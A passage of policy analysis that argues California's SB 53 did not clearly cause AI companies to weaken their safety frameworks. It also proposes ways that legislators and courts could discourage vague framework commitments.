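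The timing doesn't show that SB 53 caused companies to weaken their commitments. Anthropic blamed careless competitors for its change, and it had already widened its exception in October 2024. xAI deleted its capability thresholds in August 2025, before Governor Newsom had signed the bill. Companies were weakening their commitments when the only penalty was criticism, so competition is at least as good an explanation as fear of enforcement by the attorney general. Researchers could test whether liability is the cause by grading the frameworks again with the criteria SaferAI used in 2025, which reward firm wording. If it is, the wording should have softened more at companies above the law's $500 million revenue threshold than at companies below it.

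Legislators could also discourage vague promises by requiring a framework to state measurable thresholds and the safeguards each one triggers, so that a company couldn't escape liability by promising almost nothing. Courts could borrow a rule from insurance law, where they usually interpret an ambiguous policy against the insurer that wrote it. Under that rule, OpenAI would have weakened its defence by calling its framework "ambiguous", and every company would have a reason to write its rules clearly before releasing a model.
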